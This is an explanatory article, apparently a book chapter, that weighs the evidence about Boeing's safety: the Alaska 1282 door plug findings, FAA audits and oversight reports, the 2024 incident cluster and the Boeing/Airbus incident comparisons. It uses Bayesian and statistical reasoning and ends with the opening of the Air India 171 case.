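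### Sixteen earlier cases

The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that the probable cause of the blowout was Boeing's failure to "provide adequate training, guidance and oversight" to its factory workers, according to its news release, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). The NTSB named the FAA's weak surveillance as a contributing cause, because the FAA had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" nonconformance (work that departs from the approved design or procedure) in how workers removed parts.

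Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long, linked to several other instructions, and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. A Boeing executive told investigators that the company had tried to clarify or add information after each lapse, which made the instruction more complex over time. If each revision had a 50% chance of fixing the problem, the chance of the problem surviving all 11 would be about 1 in 2,000. This calculation overstates the case because some of the revisions came from routine reviews, but the repeated lapses are good evidence that Boeing was not addressing the cause.

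From 2018 to 2023 the instruction came up in 16 regulatory cases, half of them from the 737 line. Boeing disclosed nine of the cases itself and the FAA raised the other seven. They involved, among other things, a wing panel that came off in flight, wrongly rigged escape slides, incorrect seat fittings and unauthorised removals of fire-extinguisher lines. The mistakes would have seemed unrelated to anyone who sorted them by part, but they were all failures of the same procedure.

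The NTSB found that the FAA's surveillance, audit planning and record systems lacked the functions needed to identify repeated problems with a particular process. The FAA also destroyed case records five years after closing the cases, although problems with Boeing's instruction for removing parts went back at least ten years. It dealt with cases one at a time. When a company reports a violation itself and corrects it promptly, the FAA takes no enforcement action, which encourages honest reporting. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrective actions on the removal process, but they did not work.

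Most of the reports about the MD-11 engine mount never reached the FAA, but here the agency had 16 cases and did not connect them.

As with the House inquiry, investigators might have found trouble wherever they looked. The NTSB knew which instruction to look up, and nobody has published the number of cases for Boeing's other instructions. However, Boeing had noticed the pattern before the accident. In June 2023, three months before somebody opened the plug, it began a risk assessment called "Removals" because it had found recurring problems in its data. It had not finished the assessment when the plug blew out.

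Boeing searched its records after the accident and found that workers had opened or removed a door plug 62 times since 2018, on 28 aircraft, with the correct paperwork each time. The Alaska aircraft was not among the 28. This evidence seems to favour Boeing because it shows that workers could follow the procedure, but it does not show how often they ignored it, since the search could find only openings that somebody had recorded.

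The NTSB asked the FAA to rebuild its record systems and keep older files, according to the NTSB's page on the accident, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. It also asked Boeing to finish certifying a design change that makes sure a plug is completely closed after workers have opened it. Like the steel enclosure around the 787's battery, the change would protect the aircraft even if the same mistake happened again.

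### Why inspections reveal more than accidents

Accidents are a rare result of mistakes that may be common. Suppose a factory's workers do 100,000 jobs a year and skip a required step in 1% of them. If one skipped step in 10,000 eventually causes an accident, the factory's work causes an average of one accident every ten years. If the workers start skipping steps twice as often, the average rises to one every five years, but it could take decades to notice the change by counting accidents. An inspector who watched 2,000 jobs would expect to see 40 skipped steps instead of 20, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

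Inspections also test the manufacturer's work directly, without the effects of weather, pilots and airline maintenance.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug on 6 January, and within days Alaska and United Airlines reported loose hardware on other aircraft. This was strong evidence that the problem went beyond one aircraft.

The FAA then spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit. In March 2024 it announced multiple cases in which the companies had allegedly failed to meet quality-control requirements, but did not publish a count. The New York Times obtained a slide presentation with the figures. Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits, each a check on one part of the production process, and Spirit had failed 7 of 13. Boeing's failures involved 97 alleged instances of noncompliance.

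Boeing's failure rate was 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 47%. By contrast, the true rate of 787 battery failures was uncertain by a factor of 30 because there had been only two.

The audit recorded exactly how often Boeing failed, but a failure could be serious or trivial. Many were failures to follow an approved procedure, and some concerned paperwork. At Spirit, inspectors saw mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card. The 89 audits were also not a random sample of Boeing's work, because the FAA chose what to check after an accident.

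A larger limitation is that nobody carried out an equivalent audit of Airbus, Embraer or any other manufacturer. The table shows why this matters, assuming that a badly run manufacturer would fail 40% of such audits, that the results are independent, and that the prior probability that Boeing is badly run is 10%. If a well-run manufacturer fails a share p of its audits, the likelihood ratio is (0.4/p)³³ × (0.6/(1 − p))⁵⁶.

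| Share of audits a well-run maker would fail | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 billion | almost 100% |
| 20% | about 870 | 99% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 21% |
| 35% | 0.9 | 9% |

The largest likelihood ratios are far too high, since one bad instruction can cause several failures. But the 33 failures could be overwhelming evidence against Boeing or no evidence at all, depending on how often other manufacturers would fail the same checks, which nobody has measured. Sending the same inspectors to another manufacturer would have been more informative than doubling the number of checks at Boeing.

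The FAA could act without that comparison because its rules require a manufacturer to build aircraft to the approved design using approved processes, and Boeing was not doing so consistently. The comparison matters for judging whether Boeing is worse than its rivals.

### The expert panel and safety culture

In February 2024, as newspapers reported one Boeing incident after another, an expert panel published a review of the company's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review in a 2020 law passed after the MAX crashes, and the panel had started work in early 2023. Most of its evidence therefore predates the blowout and was not gathered to explain it.

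The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Its central finding was a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. It also found that some employees did not know how to use Boeing's systems for reporting concerns, and that managers could still retaliate against employees who did certification work for the FAA.

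The panel examined what people at Boeing understood and said, and how the company had written its procedures. It did not inspect aircraft or investigate accidents. It also did not ask employees of other manufacturers the same questions, so its findings, like the audit's, lack a comparison with other companies. Staff at many large companies might describe a similar gap between managers and workers.

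The NTSB later found something similar on the 737 line. None of the 15 people it asked there, including inspectors, front-line managers and some Spirit contractors, could explain what Boeing's safety management system was. The system is a formal, company-wide method for finding hazards, judging their risks and checking that the remedies work.

Boeing had been slow to bring its safety management system to the factory floor. It agreed to create one in 2015, in a settlement with the FAA over alleged quality and certification lapses. The system began operating in June 2021, but Boeing had not fully extended it to 737 production when the door plug blew out. None of the FAA inspectors whom the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee the system, and none had audited it. An FAA rule that took effect in May 2024 required manufacturers to have such systems and gave Boeing three years to comply.

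The NTSB's interviews also contained evidence in Boeing's favour. Most workers said they were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, and none said that anyone had pressed them to do work beyond their abilities. A few doubted that a report would change anything or feared that it would count against them. The interviews are weaker evidence of a bad culture than the committee's findings about Boeing's management during the MAX's certification. They fit a factory with many inexperienced workers and a confusing procedure at least as well as one where people were afraid to speak up.

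### The inspector general's report on the FAA

In October 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general published *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, which covered the 737 and the 787 and concluded that the FAA's processes were not effective. According to FlightGlobal's *FAA lacks adequate method to oversee Boeing production issues*, the inspector general found that the FAA "does not have sufficient information to determine risk" in Boeing's factories.

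The FAA was carrying out more audits than its rules required, the Portland television station KGW reported. But the agency did not use Boeing's data to decide where to look, and it audited only the first shift from Monday to Friday, while the Alaska plug was closed during the second shift on a Tuesday.

The inspector general also found that the FAA had not dealt with long-standing weaknesses in Boeing's supervision of suppliers, according to RTÉ's *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'*. The FAA agreed to all 16 recommendations, FLYING's *DOT Audit* reported.

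The inspector general examined the FAA's work, so the findings are only indirect evidence about Boeing's aircraft, but they affect how to interpret the record from before 2024. If an audit would catch a bad process only 3 times in 10, a clean result lowers the odds that the process is bad by just 30%. The FAA audited Boeing's quality system in June 2023. Whatever it concluded, the audit did not stop workers from opening the plug without a record three months later.

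The inspector general did not compare the FAA's oversight of Boeing with its oversight of other companies, or with European regulators' oversight of Airbus. The same gaps in oversight could therefore hide faults at other manufacturers.

### How the FAA withdrew and restored its trust

The FAA had two main ways to limit Boeing. It could restrict how many aircraft the company built, and it could take back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates from the Boeing employees who normally do it with FAA authority. Every new aircraft needs one of these certificates, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

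| Date | FAA decision | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Stopped Boeing issuing certificates for the 737 MAX | The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes |
| 2022 | Did the same for the 787 | Production quality |
| January 2024 | Capped 737 production at 38 a month | The door plug accident |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing and FAA inspectors take turns issuing certificates for both types | A review of production quality |
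| October 2025 | Raised the cap to 42 a month | Inspections of the production lines |
| July 2026 | Gave Boeing back full authority to issue certificates for both types | Eight months of similar results from Boeing and FAA inspectors |

The production cap can improve aircraft only indirectly, by giving Boeing a financial reason to fix its factories, because the company can't increase production until the regulator is satisfied. The cap was also much cheaper than a grounding, because the aircraft already in service kept flying.

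The FAA required Boeing to submit a plan, which the company delivered on 30 May 2024. When the agency announced the plan, it called for a change in Boeing's safety culture to address the company's "systemic quality assurance and production issues", according to the US Department of Transportation. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures to track, including the hours spent on rework and the number of unfinished jobs that move down the production line with an aircraft.

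Like an audit, these measures have an advantage over accident counts because they produce new data every day. They are also relevant to the Alaska accident, which began with a job done out of order. Their weakness is that Boeing records most of them itself and earns more if they improve.

In June 2025 the FAA said it was keeping the cap and would ensure that Boeing "fixes its systemic production-quality issues", as CBS News' *"Multiple system failures" led to door plug flying off Alaska Airlines flight* reported. The agency raised the cap four months later. By then Boeing had introduced new recurrent training and better oversight, among other changes, according to AVweb's *Boeing to Boost Monthly 737 Production Further in 2026*.

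As evidence for returning Boeing's certification authority, the FAA compared certifications by Boeing with those by its own inspectors and found similar results (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). This is a good test of whether Boeing's inspectors are more lenient than the FAA's, which was a reasonable worry after the MAX inquiries.

A final inspection is a poor test of whether an aircraft is well built. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the FAA itself certified the Alaska aircraft in 2023, with four bolts missing from its door plug. The cabin wall already covered the plug, so a final inspection by either organisation would almost certainly have missed the fault, and the two could have agreed that the aircraft was sound only because neither could see the problem.

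Rare faults are also hard to find in a comparison this short. If 1 aircraft in 500 had a serious hidden defect and each group certified 200 aircraft (both figures are invented), each group would have a 67% chance of having no such aircraft to find.

The FAA seems to have understood this limitation. Its Administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that inspectors would focus more on finding risks earlier in manufacturing. That would be a better use of their time if they also visit on other shifts.

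### The factories in 2026

In July 2026 Boeing (2026) said that rework on fuselages from Wichita had fallen by 30% to 40% since it bought Spirit's factory there in December 2025. At that time it was on course to build 47 of its 737s a month. In October its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, postponed that rate to early 2027 and said that Boeing would miss its target of 500 deliveries for the year, according to KSL's *Boeing share price plummets with slower 737 production* (2026).

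The Wichita factory was part of the reason. On 6 December the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried a Bloomberg report in Arabic, *مشكلات الجودة في ويتشيتا تعرقل خطط «بوينغ» لزيادة إنتاج 737 ماكس* ("Quality problems in Wichita hamper Boeing's plans to raise 737 MAX production", 2026). Improvements at the factory were taking longer than Boeing had expected. Ortberg acknowledged that the factory was not yet performing well enough to support higher production and said that slowing down was necessary for safety and quality. Wing production at Renton was another bottleneck.

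The delay may reflect stricter inspections rather than worse fuselages from Wichita. A second Al Bayan article cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Boeing's plants around Seattle had begun to refuse poorer fuselages. Inspectors were therefore catching defects earlier, which made production slower but more reliable. A factory that tightens its inspections will report more problems for a while, even if the quality of its work is unchanged or improving.

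The same change makes Boeing's rework figure harder to interpret. If Wichita now repairs defects that Renton used to repair, rework at Renton will fall even if Wichita makes as many mistakes as before. The aircraft would still be safer, because workers at Renton would have fewer reasons to open finished parts of the fuselage.

Outside evidence is mixed. Brooke Vatheuer, who is in charge of safety at Alaska Airlines, has visited Boeing's factories regularly since the accident. In an interview with The New York Times, reprinted in the Oman Observer's *Boeing tackles quality with a 'war on defects'*, she said that the work had become more orderly and meticulous and that far fewer aircraft were parked outside waiting for last-minute work. Her airline buys Boeing's aircraft, so it has a strong interest in their quality, but also in Boeing's recovery.

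In March 2026 Boeing disclosed that a machining error had scratched wires on a group of 737s, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Tumbles After Wiring Flaw Found on 737 Max Planes* (2026). The company found the fault before delivering those aircraft, so the incident is evidence that its checks were working as well as that it made a mistake.

An FAA order in November is more worrying. The agency required airlines to inspect 787s because Boeing lacked records of some production checks, which raised the possibility that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Missing paperwork also hid the Alaska plug's missing bolts. The 787 is built on a different production line, so it is now more likely that the weakness in record-keeping extended beyond Renton. How much the missing 787 records show about Boeing in 2026 depends on when the company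 built the aircraft.

Later that month the Department of Transportation's inspector general announced another audit of the FAA. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) notes that the audit began while the FAA was returning authority to Boeing and the company was struggling to raise production. *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026), from the German aviation site airliners.de, reports that the auditors will examine the FAA's newly revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers. They will also examine how the FAA checks the systems that manufacturers use to supervise suppliers in the United States and abroad.

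Unlike the 2024 report, the new audit covers other aircraft manufacturers as well as Boeing. It could show whether the FAA has inspected them all equally closely, which would help readers judge how much of Boeing's bad record reflects closer scrutiny. But it is an audit of the regulator, so it may not produce the failure rates at other factories needed for a direct comparison.

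## The Boeing incidents in the news in 2024

In the months after the Alaska Airlines accident, reporters wrote about one Boeing incident after another. In March 2024 The Conversation's *Should you be concerned about flying on Boeing planes?* listed several, including leaking fluid, a suspected engine fire and a sudden plunge that hurt dozens of passengers. People who had just read about the missing bolts had good reason to suspect a common cause. Testing that suspicion requires knowing what caused each event, and whether Boeing aircraft were having more incidents than usual or more than Airbus aircraft.

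### Six incidents and their causes

| Date | What happened | Cause, as far as known | Points mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Rudder pedals stuck as a United 737 MAX landed at Newark | Ice in a wrongly assembled part | Collins Aerospace, a supplier |
| 7 March | A wheel fell off a United 777 leaving San Francisco | Unknown | Probably airline maintenance |
| 8 March | A United 737 MAX slid off the pavement in Houston | Late braking on a wet runway | The crew |
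| 11 March | A LATAM 787 dived over the Tasman Sea | A loose switch cap on the captain's seat | The seat's maker, Boeing and the airline |
| 15 March | A United 737 landed in Oregon with a panel missing | Unknown | Probably wear or maintenance |
| 7 April | A Southwest 737 lost an engine cover at Denver | Maintenance error | Airline maintenance |

The Newark incident hurt nobody and damaged nothing, but it is the clearest case of a production fault. Just after touchdown, the pilots pushed the pedals with about 75 pounds of force and the rudder did not move. NTSB's *Mitigate Safety Concerns Involving Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2024) traces the jam to an actuator that helps steer the aircraft during automatic landings in very poor visibility. United did not use that function and had switched the actuator off, but it was still mechanically connected to the rudder. Collins had fitted a sealed bearing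 the wrong way round, and moisture had probably reached it and frozen. After an hour in a cold chamber, the actuator took 520 inch-pounds of torque to turn, compared with 2.8 at room temperature.

Collins identified 353 faulty actuators, going back to February 2017, when it moved production from Florida to Mexico. Collins made the assembly error, but Boeing had chosen Collins as the supplier, and Boeing's handbook told pilots to overpower a jammed rudder with maximum force. The NTSB warned that if the jam gave way suddenly, the rudder could swing far enough to cause a loss of control.

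The LATAM accident did the most harm. The 787 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way to Auckland when it dived, and emergency services took 12 people to hospital after it landed. AeroInside's *LATAM Chile B789 over Tasman Sea on Mar 11th 2024* (2024) reports that Australian media initially linked the dive to the aircraft's computers. That was plausible, because the FAA had ordered airlines in 2016 to restart 787s regularly to prevent all three flight control modules from resetting at once.

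According to FlightGlobal, Chilean investigators found a simpler cause. A flight attendant collecting meal trays brushed against a guard on the back of the captain's seat. The cap of the switch under the guard was loose, so the guard pressed the switch and the seat slid forward. The seat trapped the captain's crossed legs against the control column, which disconnected the autopilot.

In March 2017 Ipeco, the seat's maker, had recommended gluing these caps, and Boeing passed the advice on in a service letter later that year. The letter mentioned a seat that had moved without a command. Nobody had glued the cap on the seat in this accident. About five months later the FAA made a fix compulsory, by which time Boeing had told it of four more cases of pilots' seats moving by themselves. Boeing also used an optional letter to tell airlines about a known defect in the MD-11's engine mount. According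 to Kulasingham (2026), in *Passenger says airline withdrew payout after horror flight to Auckland*, the Chilean report found that seats had continued to move despite the corrective measures and called for "more radical measures".

The other four events are much weaker evidence about Boeing. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the loss of the Southwest engine cover "a maintenance issue" and said the aircraft had been in for maintenance the night before (Shepardson, 2024, *NTSB says Southwest engine cover loss caused by maintenance issue*). She also said it might be hard to tell whether the cover's latches were locked (Free Malaysia Today, 2024, under the same title). If so, the design shares some of the blame, as it did with the DC-10's cargo door.

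In Houston, a controller had told the crew to keep their speed up, and the captain, who thought the runway was dry, wanted to leave it quickly. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* says he switched off the automatic brakes, probably without meaning to, by retracting the panels that slow the aircraft. He started braking by hand with about 4,000 feet of runway left, although he remembered starting at 6,000. The NTSB had not assigned a probable cause by January 2026, according to Aviation A2Z's *United 737 Skids Off Runway After ATC Urges Faster Exit* (2026).

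Investigators do not appear to have published a cause for the lost wheel. The 777 was 22 years old, according to One Mile at Time's *Ouch* (2024), and an aviation expert told NBC Bay Area that investigators would focus on United's maintenance unless they found a structural problem. The panel missing from the aircraft that landed in Oregon was part of a fairing, a cover over the joint between the wing and the body. Boeing had delivered that aircraft 25 years earlier, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Boeing aircraft with missing panel lands in Oregon*.

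A 25-year-old aircraft is about as likely to lose a panel whether or not Boeing's factories had a fault in 2023. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, even for many such events combined. The reports from Newark and the Tasman Sea deserve more weight because they suggest that Boeing had weak control over its suppliers' parts and was too relaxed about known defects. Investigators had already found these problems in the cases of the 787 battery and the MD-11.

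Four of the six aircraft belonged to United. In July another United plane, a 757, lost a wheel on take-off from Los Angeles (Fortune, 2024). *Another Wheel Falls Off United Plane* (Petersen, 2024) treated the incidents as United's problem rather than Boeing's. As with USAir's 737 near Pittsburgh, the same events could count against the airline or the manufacturer. But once reporters were watching both companies, a Boeing flown by United was the most likely to make the news.

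### Four events in nine days

The four events in March happened within nine days, from the 7th to the 15th. AirlineRatings' *I would Very Happily Fly Boeing* counts 545 significant incidents involving Boeing aircraft and 515 involving Airbus aircraft from January 2023 to 23 March 2024. That is an average of about 11 Boeing incidents every nine days. Reporters could have put together a similar cluster from almost any fortnight of the previous year, for either manufacturer.

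News coverage had changed. Before January, cracked windshields and minor engine problems did not often make the news, according to Global News' *Is flying safe?* (2024). Now the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported the missing fairing under the headline *More Boeing issues*, and Travel Tomorrow called the lost wheel the latest of the manufacturer's "reputational disasters". When turbulence injured 12 people on a Qatar Airways flight that May, Fox Business put Boeing in the headline, according to *Boeing airplanes just as safe as Airbus despite media hype* (2024) in the Lynnwood Times, which is published in the Washington county where Boeing has its Everett factory.

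Counts of incidents at the time did not settle whether there were more than usual. The blog Jabberwocking quotes a Vox writer's count of 12 incidents in early 2024, against 13 in the same months of 2023. The blogger then searched for Boeing incidents alone and found a steady rise since 2020, to near the highest level in 20 years. Starting from 2020 exaggerates the rise, because the pandemic had reduced flying. Lynnwood Times found 12 Boeing incidents in US records by early June 2024, against 8 a year earlier. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least 12 of those 20 incidents would fall in 2024 about a quarter of the time.

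People tend to see a pattern in such clusters because they expect chance to be more even than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1971 that trained researchers make a related mistake, by asking psychologists how likely it was that a significant result from 20 subjects would also be significant in a new group of 10. The median answer was 85%, but the right answer was just under 50%. Tversky and Kahneman called this a belief in the "law of small numbers", the expectation that a small sample will resemble the whole much more closely than it does. Someone with this belief expects an average of two incidents a month to produce about two every month. If incidents happened randomly at that rate, there would be a 48% chance that at least one month of the year had five or more.

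In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman described availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and most thought it had more women than men. The door plug blowout similarly made Boeing's incidents easier to remember than Airbus's.

Arguments about coverage continued in November 2026, when the NTSB publicly criticised a New York Times Magazine article that suggested the foundation of the country's air safety record "may be cracking". Daleo (2026) reports in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* that the agency said the article "sensationalizes and politicizes tragedies".

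### The chart that compared Boeing with Airbus

In early 2024 many people shared a chart by Visual Capitalist, a publisher of data graphics, that showed 970 incidents for Boeing and 264 for Airbus since 2014. The yearly figures in *See How Many Airline Incidents Boeing and Airbus Have Had Each Year* (Wood) add up to the same totals. Someone could also have used them to criticise Airbus, whose count tripled from 13 to 40 between 2014 and 2023, while Boeing's only doubled.

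The aviation consultancy that published Visual Approach Analytics' *Does data show Boeing is unsafe?* reproduced the chart from the NTSB's database and found several faults:

- It included every aircraft with Boeing listed as the maker. Sixty-one of the records involved B-17 bombers and Stearman biplanes, both from the 1930s and 1940s.
- The NTSB covers accidents in the United States, but it also takes part in many foreign investigations of American-built aircraft. Minor incidents abroad are therefore far more likely to be in the database if they involve a Boeing.
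- Cargo and charter flights were in the count, and nobody has good figures for how many of those there are. They are mostly on Boeing aircraft.
- The chart did not allow for the number of flights.

Removing the first three problems left 165 incidents for Boeing and 84 for Airbus. Boeing aircraft had made about twice as many departures in the United States, so the incident rates per departure were almost the same. The Seattle Times had published similar figures, 166 and 82 for 2014–2023, but it presented them as totals and explained the difference in flights only in the text. Courtney Miller, the head of Visual Approach Analytics, wrote that a worried relative had sent him the article as proof that Boeing aircraft were unsafe.

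The corrected comparison depends heavily on the estimate of flights, and the estimates differ. Turbli estimated each maker's flights by multiplying the maker's share of the US fleet by the total number of flights, which assumes that all aircraft fly equally often.

| Boeing flights for each Airbus flight | Who uses it | Boeing's incident rate, from 166 and 82 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Lynnwood Times | 27% higher than Airbus' |
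| 2 | Visual Approach Analytics | 1% higher |
| 3 | Turbli | 33% lower |

The rates that Lynnwood Times published imply a ratio of about 1.8, which does not match the 1.6 in its own text.

The assumed ratio of flights also affects the comparison based on Turbli's list of system failures. In the last three years of the list, the split was 17 to 2. The chance of a split at least that uneven is about 11% if Boeing had three times as many flights, and about 2% if it had twice as many. This is the strongest evidence against Boeing in any of these comparisons, but it depends on singling out those three years, and many of the failures were in engines, which Boeing doesn't make.

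Engines are hard to classify. Visual Approach Analytics counted engine failures as related to the aircraft, although Boeing does not make engines. But the damage from an engine failure depends partly on how the aircraft and engine covers are built. In the 2018 accident to Southwest flight 1380, a cracked fan blade broke up the engine's inlet, and part of the inlet made a hole in the fuselage.

Most of the incidents are even weaker evidence about the maker. The Lynnwood Times attributed about 81% of the 252 it kept to human and environmental factors, and turbulence alone accounted for 29%. The database counts a passenger bumping into a flight attendant who is carrying a hot drink as one entry, the same as a fan blade failure.

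### A p-value of 0.43

Lynnwood Times also tested whether the yearly incident rates of Boeing and Airbus differed. Boeing averaged 5.47 incidents per million departures and Airbus 4.91, with a p-value of 0.4337, which the newspaper called "strong evidence" that the two rates do not differ significantly. For incidents related to the aircraft itself, excluding maintenance, the p-value was 0.939, which the newspaper called "very strong evidence".

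A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. A small p-value is evidence of a real difference. A large one means only that the data do not show a difference, either because the makers are equal or because there are too few data to tell.

The 95% confidence interval for Boeing's rate, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 18% below Airbus' rate to 41% above it. If Boeing's true rate were 25% higher, this test would miss the difference about 6 times in 10. The observed difference is only about 1.15 times as probable if the rates are equal as it is if Boeing's is 25% higher, so someone who began at even odds between those two possibilities would become about 53% confident that the rates are equal.

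The test with the highest p-value is even less informative. The rates that Jalopnik repeats, 0.39 for Boeing and 0.38 for Airbus, are based on about a dozen Boeing incidents and half a dozen Airbus incidents in ten years. The interval for Boeing runs from 80% below Airbus' rate to 86% above it. With so few incidents, the similarity of the two averages is partly a coincidence and doesn't prove that the manufacturers' underlying rates are equal.

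The data rule out the claim that Boeing aircraft have twice as many incidents per flight as Airbus aircraft. The shared chart seemed to show this, so Miller and the newspaper were right to reject the claim.

### When people start reporting more

Incident counts depend on what gets reported. Southwest filed more reports with the NTSB over the decade than any other airline, including reports of spilled hot water, passengers tripping in the aisle and runaway baggage carts. Visual Approach Analytics read every record and concluded that Southwest has a lower threshold for reporting, which it took as a sign of a strong safety culture. Because Southwest flies only Boeing 737s, its additional reports raise Boeing's count but not Airbus's.

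Publicity can change reporting quickly. Boeing employees can raise safety and quality concerns through a confidential channel called Speak Up. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) says that submissions rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024, more than tripling. Defects are very unlikely to have tripled in a year. After the door plug accident, employees had more reason to report what they saw, and Boeing had also improved the system.

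The effect on a probability can be large. The invented maker in the first section had six incidents in 2 million flights, where two were normal. A fault that tripled the rate would have produced six, and the likelihood ratio was about 13 in favour of a fault. Now suppose that publicity has doubled the share of incidents that people report. The expected count becomes 4 without a fault and 12 with one, and the likelihood ratio is

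3⁶ × e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.24

The same six incidents are now evidence against a fault, because a faulty maker under this much scrutiny would be expected to have had about twice as many. If the prior probability of a fault is 10%, the incidents lower it to about 3% instead of raising it to 60%. It would take ten incidents to produce a likelihood ratio as high as the original 13.

Nobody knows exactly how much reporting has changed. If it is equally likely that reporting doubled or stayed the same, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 and the posterior is 15%. Uncertainty about reporting therefore removes most of the evidence in the count. Counting only events that are always reported, such as destroyed aircraft, avoids the problem but leaves very few events. The cause of each incident is also still useful evidence, since the bearing in the Newark actuator was the wrong way round regardless of how many people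 were looking for faults.

### Rankings built on small counts

Rankings of manufacturers, airlines or airports by incident rate usually have small ones at both ends, because a small one's rate can be very high after only one or two events, or zero if it has had none. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the group average, as the gamma-Poisson formula does.

Kolomiiets uses a more elaborate version of the method for US airports, where the average is 29.4 runway incursions per million take-offs and landings. Two hypothetical airports that each had 150 per million last year would rank level by raw rate, even if one had 3 incursions in 20,000 movements and the other had 60 in 400,000. With a = 1, which roughly fits the real spread between airports, the estimate falls to 74 per million for the small airport but only to 141 for the large one.

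Even after shrinkage, the airports' ranking is uncertain. The 90% interval for the middle-ranked airport covers 134 of the 565 places. About half of all airports must be above the median, but Kolomiiets could identify only 199 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of incursions at an airport is also almost unrelated to their severity, with a correlation of −0.08. Barnett and Wang found something similar for airlines' incidents and death risk, so a manufacturer's total of mostly minor incidents is probably a poor guide to its risk of a crash.

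The same calculation applies to aircraft types, whose rates also vary about as much as a gamma distribution with a = 1. With the 737NG's rate of 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures as the typical value, the estimate for the A320neo rises from 0.04 to 0.05 and the estimate for the 737 MAX falls from 0.27 to 0.15. The gap narrows from about sevenfold to threefold. Shrinkage uses only the counts, however, so anyone who knew about MCAS in 2018 had good reason not to move the MAX's estimate toward the average.

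With only two large manufacturers, a ranking is almost meaningless. One of them has to come last, and if their true rates were equal, Boeing would come last about half the time.

### Travellers who avoided Boeing

Some travellers acted on the headlines, or said they would. *Clearing The Air On Boeing Incidents* (Thomas, 2024) mentions a survey in which 27% of respondents said they would avoid a Boeing jet, but does not name the survey or give the question. The travel site Kayak, which lets users filter flights by aircraft, saw a jump in people excluding Boeing, according to the Lynnwood Times. The filter is free to use, and neither the survey nor the Kayak data shows how many people paid more or changed their plans. Passengers did not avoid the DC-10 for long after it returned to service.

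Avoiding Boeing can also increase a traveller's risk if it means taking an extra flight. By Boeing's lifetime rates, the chance of a fatal hull loss is tiny either way, but it is 0.08 in a million for one flight on a 737NG and a combined 0.14 in a million for two flights on an A320.

### Why similar rates do not clear the factory

Regulators were examining Boeing more closely than Airbus because of what they had found in Boeing's factories, where the company had failed 33 of 89 FAA audits. The Lynnwood Times asked why Airbus was not getting the same scrutiny, since the two manufacturers had similar incident rates, but incident rates are a very poor measure of factory work.

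The newspaper found no manufacturing incidents for either company on US flights from 2014 to 2023. Yet during the last six of those years, Boeing's instruction for removing parts came up in 16 regulatory cases, and in September 2023 someone closed the Alaska plug without its bolts. The plug blew out five days after the period ended. A fair comparison has to be limited to US flights, but that limit also excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

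The faulty rudder actuators are another example. Collins had been delivering them for about seven years, and the Newark landing is the only incident that the NTSB report links to them. If investigators had not taken the actuator apart, the only record of the 353 faulty units would have been one database entry, under a heading such as "landing" or "flight controls".

Factory faults also affect only some of the fleet. Suppose Boeing built a tenth of its aircraft now flying in the United States during a badly run period, and these have twice the normal rate of aircraft-related incidents. Boeing's overall rate would then be 10% above normal. Boeing currently has about a dozen such incidents per decade and Airbus half a dozen, so detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 2,000 years of data.

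The similar rates are still the more useful evidence for a passenger choosing between two flights, because a fault that takes 2,000 years to detect adds very little to the risk of one trip.

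## The Air India crash of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick, crashed into a medical college after taking off from Ahmedabad. It had been in the air for about 32 seconds, according to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026). The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

No 787 had been in a fatal crash before. Boeing was still under scrutiny for the state of its factories, and many people suspected the company before investigators had reported anything. They were reasoning from Boeing's record to the cause of an accident, whereas observers in the earlier cases had used accidents as evidence about a manufacturer.

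### What people inferred from Boeing's record

Boeing's share price fell by about 5% on the day of the crash, and the Indian press began comparing the company's safety with that of Airbus. The 787's batteries had failed in 2013, and people who had worked on the aircraft had complained about how Boeing built it. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2024 that workers had forced together fuselage sections that did not fit properly. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, had said that workers left metal shavings near wiring. Boeing disputed both accounts.

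The Wire, an Indian news site, was still making this kind of argument in July 2026, when it cited the aircraft's "long history of malfunction" in discussing the cause of the crash.

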